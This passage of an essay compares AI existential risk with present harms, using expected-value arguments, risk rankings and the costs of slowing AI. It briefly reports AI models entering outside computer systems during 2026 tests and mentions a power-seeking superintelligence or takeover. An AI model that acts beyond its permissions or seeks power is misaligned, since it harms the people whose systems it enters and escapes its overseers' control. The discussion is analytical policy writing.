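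Szabo adds that new evidence is as likely to divide such a probability by some factor as to multiply it by that factor. This can't be right if the probability was reasonable to begin with. Suppose the probability is 0.1 percent, and a forthcoming study will either raise it to 1 percent or lower it to 0.01 percent. If both results were equally likely, the probability before the study should have been their average, about 0.5 percent. For 0.1 percent to be correct now, the fall has to be ten times as likely as the rise. People with a low but fragile estimate should therefore expect it to fall, but shouldn't lower it in advance for that reason. Szabo also thinks that imagination and bias inflate such estimates, and this is a good reason to lower them immediately.

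Bostrom points out that doubt about one's own reasoning can also raise a low estimate. A calculation might put the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious error, and the disaster would have a 1 percent chance in that case, the overall probability is about one in 100,000. A sceptic who uses the one-in-a-billion figure must therefore be extremely sure of the argument behind it.

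### Are the probabilities for AI tiny?

Defenders mostly reply that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant because nobody is asking people to act on one chance in 10 quadrillion. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people in AI safety, when asked how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade, gave answers such as 10, 20 or 50 percent. Its own guess is about 1 percent, roughly the share of people with red hair. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* adds that societies routinely guard against risks as small as one in a million. Nobody thinks pilots are foolish to practise for engine failure, though a jet engine fails only about once every 400,000 flight hours.

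This answers anyone who calls all concern about AI a Pascal's scam, though it doesn't show that the estimates are right. One reader of the first post says that the comparison with Pascal usually targets a different probability, the chance that the future will contain an astronomical number of people. That chance falls as extinction this century becomes more likely. The objection applies to a campaigner who says that AI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and also relies on Bostrom's 10^52 future lives, but not to one who relies on the 8 billion people alive now.

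The chance that any particular person's work will prevent the catastrophe is small too. In the discussion of Szabo's post, a commenter argued that even if AI was dangerous, the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, was very unlikely to be what saved humanity. That may have been true, but a small chance doesn't show that the work was pointless. If p is 10 percent, a donor providing a millionth of A's budget has one chance in a billion of averting extinction. A voter in a very large election and an inspector checking one bolt on a bridge also have tiny chances of making the difference, but it is still sensible to vote and inspect bridges.

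Huw Price, in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), would put most of the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger. He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals accept many false alarms about heart attacks for this reason. He suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species.

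The principle is sound, but it concerns when to take a risk seriously. A foundation also has to decide how much to spend. If p were one in 10 million, A would save eight lives on average and B would save 45,000. A few researchers could reasonably study such a risk even if it would be unreasonable for a foundation to give them its last grant.

### Other ways to rank risks

Some critics would rank risks by the strength of the evidence for them. In late 2025, El Louadi proposed a hierarchy that places observable risks (job losses, biased systems and the concentration of power in a few companies) above speculative ones (misaligned superintelligence and recursive self-improvement). This is a good defence against giving a danger attention just because someone has named it, since an invented danger stays at the bottom until somebody finds evidence for it.

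The hierarchy is meant to rank harms by evidence, but El Louadi supports its entry on job losses with a prediction that more than 300 million jobs are "at risk". The ranking also has to change when the evidence does, and AI companies have since begun to measure how much AI speeds up their research. The biggest problem is that requiring documented cases would mean never ranking extinction first, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to record it.

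Effective altruists usually ask how large a problem is, how tractable it is (how much progress extra effort would bring) and how neglected it is. Neglect matters because a million dollars adds 10 percent to the budget of a field that spends $10 million a year, but only 0.1 percent to that of a field that spends $1 billion, where the best projects are probably already funded. This was a strong argument for funding AI safety in 2014, when hardly anyone worked on it, but it gets weaker as governments and wealthy companies take up the subject. A field may also be neglected because people looked at it and found nothing useful to do, as Andrew Ng believed about killer robots.

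A third approach prioritises people who are already being harmed. Mittelstadt and Wachter, in *No need to wait for the future*, argue that focusing on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people and the planet that AI is affecting today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* applies a similar argument to poorer countries. It argues that rich parties who treat existential risk as the most important danger are trying to minimise future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering.

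Expected value doesn't account for fairness or for what a company owes the people it harms. If a company's software causes the police to arrest the wrong person, the company owes that person a remedy, and giving the money to a charity that saves more lives doesn't remove that obligation. A foundation that had no part in the arrest doesn't have the same obligation. Extinction would also kill people in poor countries, who have had the least say in how AI is built, so fairness gives them a claim to protection from that too.

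Another approach is to put first whatever cannot wait. An innocent person in a cell needs help today, while a study of how to control machines that nobody has designed may be easier in five years. On the other hand, a government can still ban a harmful use of facial recognition next year, though the harm would continue until then, but a company that publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download can never get all the copies back. Ranking risks by urgency therefore often does not match the division between present and future harms. It is also hard to apply, because it depends heavily on when superintelligence would arrive.

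### The cost of slowing down

Programme A was simple because its only cost was money. Many proposals for reducing the risk from superintelligence would also delay the benefits of AI. This is the main objection in a July 2026 essay in the magazine Persuasion, which replies to a call for an international ban on superintelligence. Its author thinks AI is much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Systems that could design a deadly virus could also help develop a universal vaccine, and AI might help with asteroids, climate change and famine. The author supports standards, testing and approval for the more powerful systems, but thinks a ban could deprive people of the tools they need to survive.

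The calculation should include these benefits, which can change the answer. If A worked by postponing AI for a year, and this delayed medicines that would have saved a million people, A would have to save 1,045,000 lives to equal B. p would then have to be above 1.3 percent instead of 0.056 percent.

The essay doesn't attempt such a comparison, and "more likely to help than to harm" would not be enough to settle it. A drug that cures nine patients in ten and kills the tenth is more likely to help, but doctors wouldn't prescribe it for a cold. The vaccine example is also less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker has to release a virus only once, while defenders have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and distribute it to billions of people. A delay does cause irreversible harm, because people die waiting for medicines, but unlike extinction, it leaves everyone else able to use AI later.

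The argument also applies only to some safety work. A ban on superintelligence would hold back any medical research that needed it, but testing existing models before release might delay each one by a few weeks. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* compares AI with solar flares, supervolcanoes and pandemics, and concludes both that AI is most likely the greatest of these risks and that it may help reduce several of the others.

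### Where the near risks end

Some of the most serious risks are hard to classify as near or far, which makes it hard to rank one kind above the other. Criminals already use AI to help them break into computers, so AI-assisted cyberattacks are a nearer risk. But an attack that cut off a continent's electricity for weeks would be a catastrophe, and a superintelligence that wanted power could use the same hacking skills.

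Biological misuse is hard to classify. Winfield counted bioterrorism as a nearer risk, while many people who study existential risk count it among the main ways humanity could end. In 2026, AI models from several companies entered outside computer systems during tests. These incidents did limited damage but involved the kind of unauthorised action people fear from much more powerful systems.

"Near" can mean that a harm will come soon, that it needs no great advance in AI, or that it will probably be small enough to recover from. The three often go together, as with biased hiring software, but biological misuse meets only the first two conditions. Superintelligence could arrive before the worst effects of climate change, which Winfield counted as a near risk, if the forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 are right.

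### Present harms that lead to catastrophe

Present harms may also make an existential catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses "risk factor" for something that might not destroy humanity's future by itself but raises the chance that something else will, or weakens the response to it. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could push countries into using nuclear weapons or inventing worse weapons.

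One of the paths they describe starts with rivalry over AI. Governments that fear falling behind cooperate less, take fewer safety precautions and spend more on autonomous weapons, all of which make war more likely. Another starts with the power of technology companies. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. A government that struggles to make a company pay for news may find it even harder to make one stop a dangerous AI project.

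The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this kind of danger "accumulative" existential risk and contrasts it with "decisive" risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence. In the first, disinformation, surveillance, insecure software and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. No single AI system has to be very intelligent for this to happen.

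If these links are real, they could matter more than the direct harm. Suppose there is a 1 percent risk of a war that would kill everyone, and Programme B cuts that risk by one part in 1,000 by reducing online fraud and disinformation. That adds 80,000 to the 45,000 lives B is expected to save.

But the extra 80,000 are just as speculative as anything claimed for A. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer their paths as a hypothesis and do not estimate how strong each link is. With enough steps, an advocate could connect almost any grievance to the end of the world. It is also a mistake to defend present victims only by linking their harms to catastrophe, because a qualified person whom biased software rejects for a job has suffered an injustice even if civilisation is in no danger.

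### Shared policies and remaining choices

People who disagree about superintelligence can still support some of the same laws. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who study AI policy, recommend what legal scholars call an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a practical measure without agreeing on why it is right. One possible example is a law requiring companies to keep records of what their AI agents do. A customer could use the records to show that an agent had cheated them, and an investigator could use them to find out how an agent got into another company's computers.

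Price also wants the two groups to work together, partly because time and money are limited and too much specialisation wastes them. He cites similar arguments by Henrik Sætra and John Danaher, and quotes a warning by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that future decisions "might be heavily constrained by decisions made now". One such decision is whether AI companies must open their systems to outside inspectors. Inspectors who already have access to today's models under discrimination law will be better placed to examine a far more capable model than inspectors who have to win access during an emergency.

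Some measures reduce one kind of risk and make another worse. A company that reads its users' conversations is more likely to notice someone trying to make a biological weapon, but it also learns about users' illnesses, politics and marriages. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) lets independent researchers look for bias and people in poor countries use the model without paying an American company, but it also lets criminals remove the safeguards. Allowing only three companies to train the most powerful systems would make those systems easier to supervise. It would also concentrate power, which El Louadi counts among the harms already happening.
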